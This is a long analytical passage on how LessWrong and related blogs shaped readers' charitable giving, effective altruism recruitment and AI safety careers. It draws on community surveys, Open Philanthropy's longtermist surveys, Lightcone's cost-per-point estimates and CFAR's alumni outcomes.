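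Readers have since become more pessimistic. In 2013 and 2016 the median respondent gave humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe on that scale, but in 2023 the median was 65%. The 2023 question had a confusing heading, which may have led some people to answer the wrong way round, so the organiser reworded it in 2024. The median answer was then a 30% chance of catastrophe, or a 70% chance of avoiding one.

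These estimates cover every kind of disaster, but AI probably explains much of the change. The median forecast for the singularity moved from 2089 in the 2013 survey to 2080 in 2016, and then to 2040 in both 2023 and 2024. In 2024, about a quarter of respondents said they were members of the AI alignment community, and another 29% answered "sorta".

Progress in language models explains this shift better than the essays do. Yudkowsky had published The Sequences by 2009, and people who read them in 2013 mostly expected the singularity late in the century. Language models improved greatly between 2016 and 2023, and readers began to expect it sooner, as did many people who had never heard of LessWrong. The essays may have made some readers quicker to see the new systems as dangerous, but the surveys didn't measure that.

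### How much do readers give?

Most readers who answer questions about charity give something, but the typical amount is small. In 2013, about 36% had given nothing in the previous year. The 2016 figures below appear to leave out people who gave nothing, so they are too high to compare directly with the others.

| LessWrong survey | People who gave a figure | Mean gift | Median gift | Top quarter gave at least |
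|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,231 | $1,181 | $50 | $400 |
| 2016 | 820 | $2,915 | $353 | not reported |
| 2023 | 298 | $10,733 | $100 | $2,000 |
| 2024 | 160 | $7,085 | $300 | $5,000 |

The mean is far above the median because a minority of donors give most of the money. In the 2012 survey, about 22% of donors had given $1,000 or more, and they gave 81% of the total. The mean matters to a charity, which can spend one large gift as easily as many small ones, but the median is a better guide to how reading the blogs affects an ordinary person's giving.

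In 2023 the mean reported donation was more than 100 times the median. The published standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary, was $116,676. With 298 answers, that is only possible if at least one person reported giving more than $1.2 million, which would be about 40% of the total. That person may be very rich and have really given the money. But two people in the same survey said they were practically certain that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus, so the answer could also be a joke.

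Even the medians probably overstate how much readers give, because donors have more reason than non-donors to answer the question about charity. Only 160 of the 279 respondents to the 2024 survey answered it, and at least a quarter of those had given nothing. If everyone who skipped it had also given nothing, the median would be zero. The same is true of the 2023 survey. People skip questions for many reasons, so the true median is probably between zero and the reported figure.

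In *Portrait of EAs I know*, a blogger called su3su2u1 mocked effective altruists for talking about giving more than they gave. It listed two figures for 2013: several hundred hours spent arguing about the most effective way to donate, and $200 donated. Someone who ran a student effective altruism club replied angrily that many of its members were in debt and skipping meals. Alexander answered that people give when they can afford to. He had been giving 10% of his salary, about $5,000 a year, since starting a paid medical residency two years earlier. Five years before, he said, he would have been writing excitedly about effective altruism and reporting $0 on the survey.

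The later surveys give his answer some support. In 2013 the median respondent was 25 and 40% were students. By 2024 the median age was 31 and only 19% were students. The median gift rose from $50 to $300, and the amount that put someone in the top quarter rose from $400 to $5,000, much faster than prices. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 survey had far fewer respondents and most of them were different people. The typical gift was also still far below the movement's ideals. In 2024 it was less than half a per cent of the median reported income of $65,000.

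### Do effective altruists give more than other readers?

In 2013, the readers who called themselves effective altruists gave an average of $2,503, compared with an average of $523 for the others. The effective altruists were about a third of those who answered and gave roughly 70% of the money.

The gap between typical members of each group was much smaller. In *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern combined the 2013 and 2014 surveys, dropping people who had answered both, and found that the median effective altruist gave $100, compared with $42.50 for everyone else. Gwern was checking su3su2u1's claim that the median effective altruist gave nothing, which turned out to be wrong. Among people of the same age and income, effective altruists gave roughly three to four times as much as others. That estimate uses only about 350 of the 2,253 people in the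 data, mainly because it relies on a question that was only in the 2014 survey.

Some of the gap comes from how people choose the label. One reader commented under the 2013 results that they agreed with the movement's philosophy and had considered ticking the effective altruist box, but decided not to because they had just been reminded that they had given nothing that year. If many people reason like this, effective altruists will appear more generous even if the ideas have changed nobody's giving, because those who agree but don't give don't tick the box.

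Guilt doesn't seem to explain the larger gifts. In 2016 about 30% of respondents said effective altruism had caused them moral anxiety, and another 11% said it had, but only because they worried about everything. Effective altruists who felt this anxiety gave an average of $1,842, and those who didn't gave $1,838. Among other readers, those who felt it gave less on average ($258) than those who didn't ($480), perhaps because people who can't afford to give are more likely to feel bad about it.

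Giving is similarly lopsided among effective altruists in general, many of whom never read these blogs. The *EA Survey 2017 Series* reported a mean gift of $9,510 for 2016 and a median of $655. Huw Thomas analysed the same answers and found a median of $1,538 for non-students and $154 for students. The 405 people who planned to earn to give supplied 57% of the money. Thomas also found that people who answered in more than one year tended to report larger gifts over time, but those who had lost interest were less likely to answer again.

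### Malaria or AI?

Readers have given more to global health than to work on AI risk. In 2016 the largest recipient named in the survey was the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, with $483,935 from 254 people. MIRI, which works on AI risk, received $141,793 from 100 people.

The malaria charity, two deworming charities and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, together received about $715,000, or 30% of everything respondents said they had given. MIRI and the other charities working on existential risk received about $311,000, or 13%, and not all of that was for AI. CFAR, the rationality charity, received a further $127,000.

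In 2013 MIRI and CFAR together received about $366,000, roughly a quarter of the total, though at least three-quarters of respondents gave them nothing. All other existential risk charities received about $7,000. In 2016 those other charities received $169,000, while MIRI and CFAR received less than in 2013, even though nearly twice as many people took the survey. With so few donors, one or two people changing their minds could account for much of this change.

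Donations are a poor measure of how many readers accepted the case about AI. Readers who worried about AI could still have good reasons to give money for bed nets, whose results were much easier to measure. Large donors were also starting to fund AI safety, so a $100 gift may have seemed more useful elsewhere. A programmer who accepted the case might also have left a job to work on alignment without donating anything.

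### Who keeps the 10% pledge?

Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income, for the rest of their working lives, to the charities they think do the most good. Unlike the four-step argument for giving, the pledge sets an amount. In a 2014 essay, "Nobody Is Perfect, Everything Is Commensurable", Alexander recommended it to readers who felt that no amount would ever be enough. He admitted that 10% was arbitrary, but thought a standard people could meet was better than one that made them give up.

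Pledge records show who signed, but not what persuaded them. Alexander was probably the pledge's best-known advocate among these readers, and his own giving made his advice credible. But many of the readers who signed also had friends in the movement or had read Singer, so he can't be credited with every signature.

Many people who sign the pledge give less than they promised, at least in some years. In one survey of effective altruists, the median person who had taken the pledge reported giving 7.22% of their income that year, so more than half gave less than 10%. Some of them were students or out of work, and some had signed too recently to have given for a full year, so the share who had broken the pledge was smaller.

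The wider movement falls further short of giving 10%. Rethink Priorities' *Donations*, an analysis of the 2020 EA Survey, found that about 20% of respondents had given at least 10% of their income in 2019. Among people in full-time work who earned more than $10,000, the median donation was 2.92% of income. That group excludes students, so youth can't fully explain the low giving.

People plan to give much more than they have given so far. Someone who reviewed an earlier survey of effective altruists found that many who had given nothing in 2013 promised to start. For roughly every two who intended to give 10%, one intended to give far more, such as half their income or everything above basic living costs. Some of them may have done so, but a pledge of 90% from someone who has never given anything is weak evidence of future giving, and a small regular donation would be more convincing.

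### How many readers gave a kidney?

In October 2023 Alexander published "My Left Kidney", an essay about donating one of his kidneys to a stranger. He pointed out that a quarter to half of Americans tell pollsters they would do this, but only about 200 a year donate.

LessWrong's 2023 survey opened about five weeks later and included a question about donating a kidney to a stranger. Of the 444 people who answered, one had donated, ten had tried to, and 433 had not tried or did not want to. Hospitals take months to screen a donor, so the one who donated had almost certainly started before the essay appeared. The answers are useful mainly as a baseline. The 2024 survey could have shown whether the number rose, but its organiser dropped the kidney question and kept the one about giving blood.

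One in 444 is still far above the rate among Americans in general. But it is one person in a survey that anyone could choose to take, which is too little evidence to conclude that LessWrong readers are hundreds of times more likely to donate.

Readers respond more readily when the action requires no sacrifice. For the 2024 elections, some American cities had a voting guide for local Astral Codex Ten readers. About half of the survey respondents who had voted in one of those cities said the guide changed their vote, and the blog put the total at about 500 votes. These readers were going to vote anyway and only had to mark a different name, which is much easier than giving away a tenth of their income or an organ.

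### Were the givers already generous?

Readers who give may have been generous before they found the blogs. In 2016, 39% of respondents said effective altruism had caused them to make donations they would not otherwise have made. This is the most direct evidence in any of the surveys, and it suggests an effect on hundreds of people. But it depends on respondents' guesses about what they would have done otherwise. Someone who switched their donations from a local hospice to bed nets could also honestly answer yes without giving more money overall.

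Alexander's 2013 survey provides two rough tests of whether effective altruists were kinder to begin with. Among effective altruists, 51% had given blood, compared with 47% of other readers. In a game where players could either raise the value of a prize or improve their own odds of winning it, 73% of effective altruists chose to raise the prize, compared with 70% of other readers. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the movement didn't simply attract the most generous readers, who would probably have stood out on these measures too.

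The tests are far from conclusive. One effective altruist commented that they had stopped giving blood because they didn't think it was effective. In the prize game, a player who planned to give the winnings to charity might have had an altruistic reason to improve their own odds.

The 2012 survey suggests that the ideas affected which causes people gave to more than whether they gave at all. One analysis compared consequentialists with everyone else. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, as Yudkowsky does in his essays on charity. About 61% of each group had given something, but 15% of the consequentialists had given to MIRI or CFAR, compared with 6% of the others. The analyst doubted that consequentialism was the main cause of this difference, because consequentialists were more involved in LessWrong.

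Consequentialists gave about 1.9 times as much to charity as other readers of the same age, income and religious belief. Religious readers also tended to give more, and presumably few of them learned to do so from the site, since most people there are atheists.

Only a record of the same people's giving before and after they found the blogs could show how much their giving changed. Even that might not be enough, because most people earn more as they get older and give more as a result. Gwern made this point with an imaginary 20-year-old who gives $60 instead of $20 because of effective altruism. A survey of 20-year-olds can't show whether that person would have been giving $50,000 a year by the age of 50 anyway, in which case the movement has gained very little, or whether the early habit leads to the $50,000, in which case it has gained a great deal.

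## How many effective altruists and AI safety workers came through this writing?

To find out what share of effective altruists or AI safety workers came through the blogs, researchers have to ask people who already act on these ideas what they credit. Surveys of the blogs' readers can't show this because they leave out everyone who came another way. Volunteers began doing this in 2014 with the EA Survey, an open questionnaire for effective altruists that Rethink Priorities now runs. Open Philanthropy surveyed a smaller group in 2020 and 2023, inviting people it thought were doing especially valuable work to protect the long-term future.

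### A shrinking share of a growing movement

In 2014 LessWrong introduced more respondents to effective altruism than any other source (39.1%, according to Rethink Priorities). By 2024 its share had fallen to the 7% that Wise cited. In a separate survey question, respondents can tick everything that was important for getting them involved. In 2014, 44.1% ticked LessWrong, and since 2017 about 20% have.

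The careers charity 80,000 Hours introduced a growing share of respondents as LessWrong's share shrank. Its share rose from between 3% and 5% in 2014 and 2015 to 15.8% in 2024, when only personal contacts introduced more (17.9%). That year, 59.2% said 80,000 Hours had been important for getting them involved.

The 2014 figure probably exaggerates how much LessWrong mattered. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Hurford, Reese and colleagues) counted 813 effective altruists, of whom 255 (31%) had first heard of the movement on LessWrong. The later figure of 39.1% matches 255 out of 653, which excludes people who answered "other" or left the question blank. The survey went out on LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, in Facebook groups, and to mailing lists for MIRI and for people who had attended CFAR's workshops. GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism did not share it, partly because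 the organisers had planned badly. At least 288 of the 813 reached the survey through the link on LessWrong.

Oversampling can't fully explain this result, though. 80,000 Hours had separately asked its members how they learned about effective altruism, and LessWrong came second, behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. Hurford and colleagues took this as a sign that their result was not a fluke. The exact share in 2014 is unknown, but LessWrong was clearly one of the main ways people came to the movement.

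Respondents may also misremember how they discovered the movement. Fewer than half of the people who clicked the LessWrong link in 2014 said they had found the survey on LessWrong. Some may have got the link from a friend and reasonably credited the friend. But if people's answers about something that happened minutes earlier don't match the link they clicked, their accounts of what happened years ago deserve some caution.

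A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people are coming from LessWrong. In 2014 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that the world had between one and two thousand effective altruists. Suppose there were 1,500 and LessWrong had introduced 39% of them, about 585 people. If the movement then grew to 8,400 without LessWrong introducing anyone else, those 585 people would make up 7% of it. If it grew by more than that, LessWrong must have kept introducing people, or its share would have fallen below 7%. Nobody knows how large the movement is now, so the surveys can't show whether the yearly number rose or fell. They do show that LessWrong became less important relative to other routes, since recent joiners are less likely to name it than early ones.

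About three times as many respondents in 2024 said LessWrong helped get them involved in effective altruism as said it introduced them to it. Many of them, then, had already heard of it from a friend, a book or 80,000 Hours, and LessWrong gave them more to read or people to argue with. Counting only first encounters leaves out LessWrong's role in getting these people involved.

### Is Astral Codex Ten replacing LessWrong?

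The share of survey respondents who first heard of effective altruism through Alexander's blog rose from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024. Most of that increase may only reflect who heard about the survey, because 14.6% of the 2024 respondents came to it from Astral Codex Ten. Without them, the blog's 2024 share is 4.6%.

Leaving these people out probably makes the share too low, because someone who learned of effective altruism from Alexander is more likely than others to read his blog today, and so to click on a link there. The true share is probably between 4.6% and 8.4%. The same problem affects the share who said the blog was important for getting them involved, which was 25.4% with these respondents and 16.8% without them.

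People who discover effective altruism through Alexander also tend to stay less involved. Among less engaged respondents in 2024, 11.9% had first heard of effective altruism on his blog, compared with 5.4% of highly engaged ones. Personal contacts and local groups were more common sources among the highly engaged. Someone can read a blog for years without getting more involved, whereas someone who joins a student group has already met other effective altruists.

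Other parts of the survey suggest that writing matters less than one might expect, and that much of the influential writing came from outside the rationalist community. In 2024, 12.7% of respondents had first heard of the movement from a book, article or blog post. Of those who gave details, 34.7% named Singer, 18.9% named MacAskill and 3.7% named Yudkowsky. Only 2.6% named Alexander, but the survey listed his blog as a separate option. About five of the 111 people who named a particular book named HPMOR. Others mentioned the novel after ticking LessWrong, so the true number is higher.

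The largest category, personal contacts, could include a lot of indirect influence from the forums. If a LessWrong reader tells a friend about effective altruism, the friend will credit the reader. Other people name LessWrong even though a friend sent them there. The surveys can't show which error is larger.

### Are people from LessWrong more worried about AI?

People introduced to effective altruism through LessWrong were much more likely than others to support work on AI or the long-term future. In the 2018 EA Survey, they made up 12% of all respondents but 26% of those who supported such work.

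In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 respondents, 300 of whom support such work, LessWrong would have introduced 120 of the respondents and 78 of the supporters. So 65% of the people from LessWrong (78 of 120) would support the work, compared with 30% of respondents overall. People from LessWrong are about 2.2 times as likely as the average respondent to support it, and about 2.6 times as likely as people who came from elsewhere. These ratios don't depend on the assumed number of supporters.

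The difference could mean that the essays persuaded people, or that LessWrong attracted people who already liked thinking about computers and the distant future. Probably both are partly true. The survey recorded where people first heard of effective altruism and what they supported in 2018, but not what they believed before they found LessWrong. People who supported work on poverty showed roughly the opposite pattern, with smaller differences.

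Among respondents who reached the 2014 survey through the LessWrong link, more supported work on poverty (66%) than work on existential risk (46%). They could choose as many causes as they liked, and many evidently chose both.

By 2024, AI had become a leading cause for the movement. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises a survey of roughly 1,850 respondents, in which AI risk and global health tied as the highest-rated causes. About 70% thought each should be a top or near-top priority, and 35% put AI in the top category, compared with 30% for global health. Highly engaged effective altruists rated AI higher than less engaged ones, who preferred global health and climate change.

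On average, respondents would give about 37% of the movement's resources to causes that help people now, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. Half the movement has not switched its focus to AI, even if AI gets most of the public attention.

Respondents' rating of AI as a cause rose steadily while the share who had found effective altruism through LessWrong fell. The people LessWrong introduced can't account for the rise by themselves. Even if all of them had called AI a top priority in 2024, they would have made up only about a fifth of those who did. Most of the rest had heard of effective altruism elsewhere, and came to worry about AI through 80,000 Hours, friends, Bostrom's book or the news. LessWrong had influenced some of those sources, but the survey can't measure that influence.

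### Open Philanthropy's invitation-only survey

The EA Survey is of little use for studying people who work on AI or other existential risks, because many effective altruists never do. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of longtermists, which ran from September to November, is more useful. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, designed it with a colleague, Claire Zabel, and analysed the answers. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the purpose was to learn which efforts had brought people into this work, so that Open Philanthropy could make better grants.

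Open Philanthropy asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers looked valuable and had come to look more valuable since mid-2017. As a guideline, advisers were to recommend someone if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person from being magically barred from the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take the survey and offered them $200 each. Although the survey probably took about three hours, 217 people answered.

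About 90% of the people invited responded, so the results depend little on whether LessWrong readers are unusually keen to fill in surveys, which was a serious problem in 2014. They depend much more on whom the advisers knew. Some advisers worked at organisations that respondents were about to rate, and a person doing excellent work far from these social circles would probably not have been invited.

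Open Philanthropy also weighted each respondent by its best guess at how much good their career would do. A respondent with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with a weight of 50. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much higher. Rose admitted that ranking careers in this way felt "weird and risky", and that Open Philanthropy would have changed some of the weights a year later. Most results were similar with or without the weights, but OpenAI scored much better with them because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that working there had increased their impact.

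Respondents first described, in their own words, what had increased the good they could expect to do compared with people of similar background and ability, such as siblings or classmates. They then picked the four most important factors. They gave 867 answers, including medical school and a supportive family. Only about half clearly concerned effective altruism, rationality or related ideas.

Next they rated a list of 34 organisations, written works and places for discussion. An influence earned 1 point if it had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and lost the same number of points for hindering to the same degree. Finally, respondents chose the three listed influences that had helped them most. This gave Open Philanthropy four measures: how often people mentioned something unprompted, how often they put it among their top four factors, how many points it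 earned, and how often they put it among their top three influences.

### What the longtermists credited

Rose recommended giving the four measures equal weight. By that standard, the top influences were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer. A second group, made up of LessWrong, CFAR and OpenAI, matched them on some measures but did worse on others. Open Philanthropy had asked people to credit Yudkowsky's writing separately from the rest of LessWrong, so a single entry for both would have scored higher.

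Yudkowsky's essays competed with whole organisations that had staff and budgets. But the results don't support the claim that most of these people owed their careers to him, since no influence earned more than 10% of the points. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought it plausible that a few efforts would be more than 100 times as important as the rest. According to Open Philanthropy, the highest-scoring influence on the list earned only about 40 times as many points as the lowest-scoring one.

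Respondents gave organisations 60% to 70% of the credit they assigned to the 34 influences, and gave books, blogs and other works 20% to 30%. Rose also ran a count that used only the top-four answers and included conversations and other direct contact with particular people. In that count, the share for written works dropped to about 15%, and those people received about 30%.

The answers about first encounters were similar to those in the EA Survey, with a somewhat larger share coming from LessWrong and HPMOR. Rose was surprised that classes at school or university, which introduced only about 4% of respondents, had introduced more people than Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. About 36% of first encounters involved someone the respondent knew, even if that person only recommended a website. Nobody was named more than twice, so a few very persuasive recruiters could not account for these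 introductions.

The survey missed many of the people LessWrong reached in its busiest years, from 2011 to 2013. Most of the effects it recorded happened between 2015 and 2018, partly because Open Philanthropy looked for people whose careers had recently taken off. Someone who found The Sequences in 2010 and was a well-known researcher by 2017 would probably not have received an invitation. For the same reason, the survey came too early to show much of the rebuilt site's effect.

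### How far can one trust the answers?

What people credited depended partly on how Open Philanthropy asked. The clearest example is Open Philanthropy itself, which ranked first or second when respondents chose from the list or rated everything on it, but 13th or 15th when they answered in their own words. People may have forgotten about a grant until they saw the funder's name. They also knew that Open Philanthropy would see their names with their answers. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's ranking.

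Prompting had the opposite effect on local and university groups. They ranked first, or tied for first, when people answered in their own words, but fourth or seventh when people saw the list. Rose suspected that people asked whether a named organisation helped them sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like it. But a list can also remind people of things that really did help, so neither way of asking is clearly better.

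Respondents weren't always consistent, either. Rose checked 50 of them closely and found that about a fifth had named an organisation, a work or a forum among their top four factors in life, but later left it out of their top three influences in favour of something they hadn't put in their top four. These were thoughtful people who spent hours on the survey, but it is difficult to know which of many influences changed one's life, and harder to say what would have happened without it.

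The survey also records successes almost exclusively. Someone who read LessWrong, considered a career in AI safety and chose another career would not have received an invitation, nor would someone who was so put off by the site that they wanted nothing more to do with the subject. If a forum inspired ten people and drove away twenty equally promising ones, a survey like this would include the ten and miss the twenty.

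Even so, respondents were more likely to say they felt negatively about the rationalist influences than about others, and more likely to say that the rationalist ones had made it harder for them to do good. Rose classified ten of the 34 influences as rationalist or close to it. The pattern did not hold for all ten, and some had high scores overall. Negative ratings were rare in general, making up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences. But the survey missed people who had been driven away, and the site may have put off some of them.

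### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023 with about 350 people. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a later post from the same team, describes the people in both surveys as employees of AI companies, staff at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team wanted to learn what works and to evaluate its own grants. It had funded many of the programmes it asked about, so it had some interest in finding that they worked.

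Respondents went through a long list of possible influences and chose the four that had mattered most. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, published some of the totals in late 2024, rounded to the nearest five:

| Influence | Respondents who put it in their top four |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 |
| University groups | 90 |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 70 |
| Open Philanthropy | 60 |
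| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 |
| LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky's writing | 40 |
| Lightcone's other work | 15 |

About 13% of respondents chose Yudkowsky's writing as one of their four most important influences, and about 11% chose the rest of LessWrong. Some may have chosen both, so the share who chose at least one is between about 13% and 24%.

This is probably the best available estimate of how many people working on AI safety and similar problems give the forums a large part of the credit. But it covers only people whom Open Philanthropy had noticed and admired, not all of whom worked on AI. It also leaves out people for whom the forums were the fifth-largest influence, and people who learned the same ideas from an 80,000 Hours adviser who had read The Sequences.

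Some researchers think a single post had a much larger effect. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay on LessWrong announcing that MIRI would pursue "death with dignity", because he saw so little hope that humanity would survive AI. The alignment researcher John Wentworth later wrote that he would not be surprised if most people who entered the field over the next year did so mainly because of that post. He based this on occasional conversations with newcomers. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, which gave many people a new reason to think about AI whether or not they had read Yudkowsky. The 2023 survey can't show whether Wentworth was right, because few people who had entered the field so recently would have been well known enough to be invited.

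### Was LessWrong a cheap way to bring people in?

Open Philanthropy also divided some organisations' budgets by the points they had earned in 2020, after weighting the points by how valuable it thought each respondent's career would be. These were the costs per point:

| Organisation | Cost per weighted point |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a summer programme for gifted school students | $9 |
| LessWrong since its 2017 relaunch | $46 |
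| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, including the EA Forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

A point is a small unit. If a respondent with a weight of 50 said that LessWrong had helped a lot, that answer would be worth 500 points (10 × 50), or $23,000 of LessWrong's spending at $46 per point. That is very cheap if the person goes on to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe and would not have done so otherwise. The survey had questions about what would have happened without each influence, but the points don't account for the answers.

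LessWrong also looks cheap because most of the work doesn't appear in its budget. Lightcone pays for developers, moderators and servers, but the people who write posts and comments are mostly unpaid. SPARC looks cheap for the same reason, since volunteers do most of the work there. A fair comparison with 80,000 Hours, which pays its writers and advisers, would include the value of this unpaid time.

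Lightcone published this table in the same appeal as the 2023 totals, while trying to raise about $3 million. The ranking was incomplete because Open Philanthropy had chosen organisations partly for how easy their budgets were to find, and Lightcone left out one that had done worse than LessWrong and had asked not to appear. The numbers came from Open Philanthropy, but Lightcone had a strong incentive to publish numbers that made it look good.

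For 2023 Habryka made a cruder calculation himself. He divided the number of times people chose each influence by what it cost over the roughly three years the survey covered. Lightcone got 6.8 mentions per million dollars, counting LessWrong but not Yudkowsky's writing, whose cost he couldn't estimate. 80,000 Hours got 6.4, and the effective altruism conferences got 3.6. Habryka called this "an abuse of numbers" and thought it showed only that Lightcone could compete with the best.

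Even that cautious reading is generous. The totals were rounded to the nearest five, so Lightcone's 55 mentions could have been anywhere from about 50 to 60, and rounding alone could put it behind 80,000 Hours. Habryka also left out the money Lightcone spent on Lighthaven, its conference venue in Berkeley, which cost $16.5 million to buy and about $6 million to renovate. He had good reason to, since the venue could hardly have influenced people surveyed in early 2023, but donors in late 2024 were being asked to support the venue as well as the website.

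### Rose's defence of the estimates

Rose, who had by then worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, commented under the appeal. Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, because Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of its money, had withdrawn from this kind of work. Rose thought the surveys were good evidence that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had affected many careers in AI safety, and that the method behind the cost estimates broadly made sense. Enough people had mentioned LessWrong that a few unusual answers were unlikely to have distorted the result.

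Unlike some donors, Rose did not feel indebted to LessWrong and had often felt out of step with its culture. This makes Rose's endorsement more credible than one from a devoted reader, although Rose was also defending surveys and grants that Rose had worked on.

In the same comment, Rose doubted that the surveys captured harm well, since Open Philanthropy had chosen people who had turned out well by its standards. Rose added that a critic could accept that important discussions happen on LessWrong and still think they would go better somewhere else. That objection depends on how good the alternative would have been, which the surveys don't measure.

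Rose's last caveat matters most to donors, who need to know what their next dollar will achieve. The cost per point is an average over everything LessWrong has spent. Readers will keep writing posts whether or not Lightcone hires another developer, so extra money may achieve much less per dollar than the average. Rose guessed that returns fall off three to ten times more steeply at LessWrong than at many other organisations Open Philanthropy funds, but called this "a very made-up number". If it were right to correct for this by tripling LessWrong's cost relative to the others, a point would cost $138 there, compared with $88 at 80,000 Hours.

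## What happens between reading and a change of career?

In surveys, people name what influenced their careers, often years later, but their answers give little detail about how someone who enjoyed a few essays ended up working in AI safety. The usual route begins with reading and commenting. Some readers then go to a meetup and make friends there, and some of these readers later take a course or a workshop. A grant or a fellowship of a few months lets a person try research, and a job may follow. People skip steps, and most readers never go beyond reading and commenting.

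### From reading to writing

Lightcone Infrastructure thinks the slowest part is becoming an active contributor to LessWrong, which, "when it happens", usually takes three or four years of meeting people in person and discussing the ideas with friends. Some people may find a job in the field sooner, or without ever writing a post. The estimate is an impression, and Lightcone had a reason to stress in-person contact because it was asking donors to support its venue, Lighthaven. But the estimate fits one count in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, in which particular people received more credit than written works.

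Learning about alignment from public writing has become much quicker. Lightcone estimates that in 2017 it took more than 200 hours, if it was possible at all, because newcomers depended on conversations with a few researchers. By 2020, many people could learn enough to contribute in 20 to 30 hours. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote that year that the AI Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

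One post helped Evan Hubinger, later a researcher at Anthropic, decide what to work on. Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, had a plan for training AI systems that can do more than the people supervising them, but few outsiders could follow it. In 2018 Alex Zhu, who worked independently, published a long list of questions and answers about the plan. Hubinger wrote that he had understood only "bits and pieces" of it before, and that Zhu's post was a major reason he eventually came to work on it. So the post changed which part of AI safety he worked on, rather than bringing him into the field. John Wentworth described a similar experience with a series by two MIRI researchers, which was the first thing he had read about alignment that seemed to ask the right questions. Lightcone picked both comments as endorsements, so they don't show how common such cases are.

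Writing on LessWrong can also earn a newcomer acceptance among researchers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, people become members of the AI Alignment Forum by gaining existing members' trust, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Moderators don't consider a job in the field sufficient, so a student without a degree can be admitted before a professor who has never posted.

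Lighthaven is meant to help with the next stage. Its designers filled it with nooks where two to six people can talk, because the crowds that form in conference hallways are too big for a good conversation. Lightcone hopes people who come for a weekend will return for a fellowship, and a few will stay for years. In late 2024, Lightcone was supporting six people there long-term. It expected to wait another two or three years to learn whether the venue had improved the writing on LessWrong.

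### The routes that Ahmed and co-authors describe

In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), Ahmed and co-authors begin with an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models while reading the forums' safety papers in the evenings. The paper treats effective altruists, longtermists and AI safety researchers as a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. It then examines four kinds of activity that hold the community together and spread its ideas:

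- **Web forums and career advice.** Newcomers learn which problems the community considers important and which jobs might help.
- **Forecasting.** Estimates of when AI will match or overtake people give readers a deadline, and a reason not to finish a long degree first.
- **Research papers.** Researchers turn a general fear about AI into technical problems that a student can start on.
- **Prize competitions.** Funders offer money for work on questions they have chosen, which can attract people who have never visited the forums.

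This is a qualitative study of the community's practices, so it can't show how many people took each route. Someone like the imaginary student takes several.

### What did CFAR's workshops change?

CFAR, a charity that teaches rationality, tried harder than most organisations to find out what became of its students. CFAR (2017) counted 894 alumni and judged that 159 of them, or 18%, were likely to do more good because of their contact with CFAR. To qualify, a person had to be on a path that CFAR considered valuable and much better than their previous one, and CFAR had to have played a significant part in the change. For donors, the minimum was generally an extra $5,000 to effective charities.

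| Main way in which the person was doing more good | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Donating money | 32 |
| Preparing for a technical career in AI safety, with no job or record of work yet | 28 |
| Other careers inspired by effective altruism | 27 |
| Working at effective altruist or AI organisations, such as GiveWell or DeepMind | 19 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| Working or collaborating with MIRI | 15 |
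| Working with CFAR or its summer programmes for students | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

CFAR's staff decided who counted as a success, and they included plans as well as results. But about half the alumni never answered the survey, and CFAR could rarely count them as successes, so it may have missed some. Either way, few alumni had gone on to AI safety jobs. Even if everyone in the rows for organisations and MIRI worked on AI, they would make up less than 4% of alumni.

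Of the people who had already been involved with effective altruism or the rationalist community, 32% qualified, compared with 14% of newcomers. Among those who qualified, 29% had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of other respondents. CFAR warned that these differences might not be causal, since someone who is already enthusiastic is more likely both to move and to change career.

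CFAR then approached 29 of its most successful alumni for interviews. It dropped five because the workshops didn't seem to have affected them much, and two more didn't reply or didn't want a profile. Interviewers asked the remaining 22 what "counterfactual you" would be doing without CFAR. This was a good way to reduce flattery, because people like to think they would have done something worthwhile anyway. Twelve of the 22 were working on AI safety. All twelve had known about AI risk before their first workshop, and for eight it was already a major focus, but the workshops helped some of them decide what to do about it.

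Benya Fallenstein is CFAR's main example. She had collaborated with MIRI while studying at the University of Vienna, and MIRI had discussed hiring her, but she felt unable to leave her PhD and could not say why. Soon after a workshop in July 2013, she talked it through with a CFAR staff member, using a technique that breaks an action down into the goals it serves. She worked out what bothered her about leaving, realised she could fix it, and made plans to join MIRI. She became the first major researcher MIRI hired after it decided to focus on technical work. CFAR tells this story to demonstrate its own value, but the details are believable, and in its account the workshop came at the end of a process that had begun long before.

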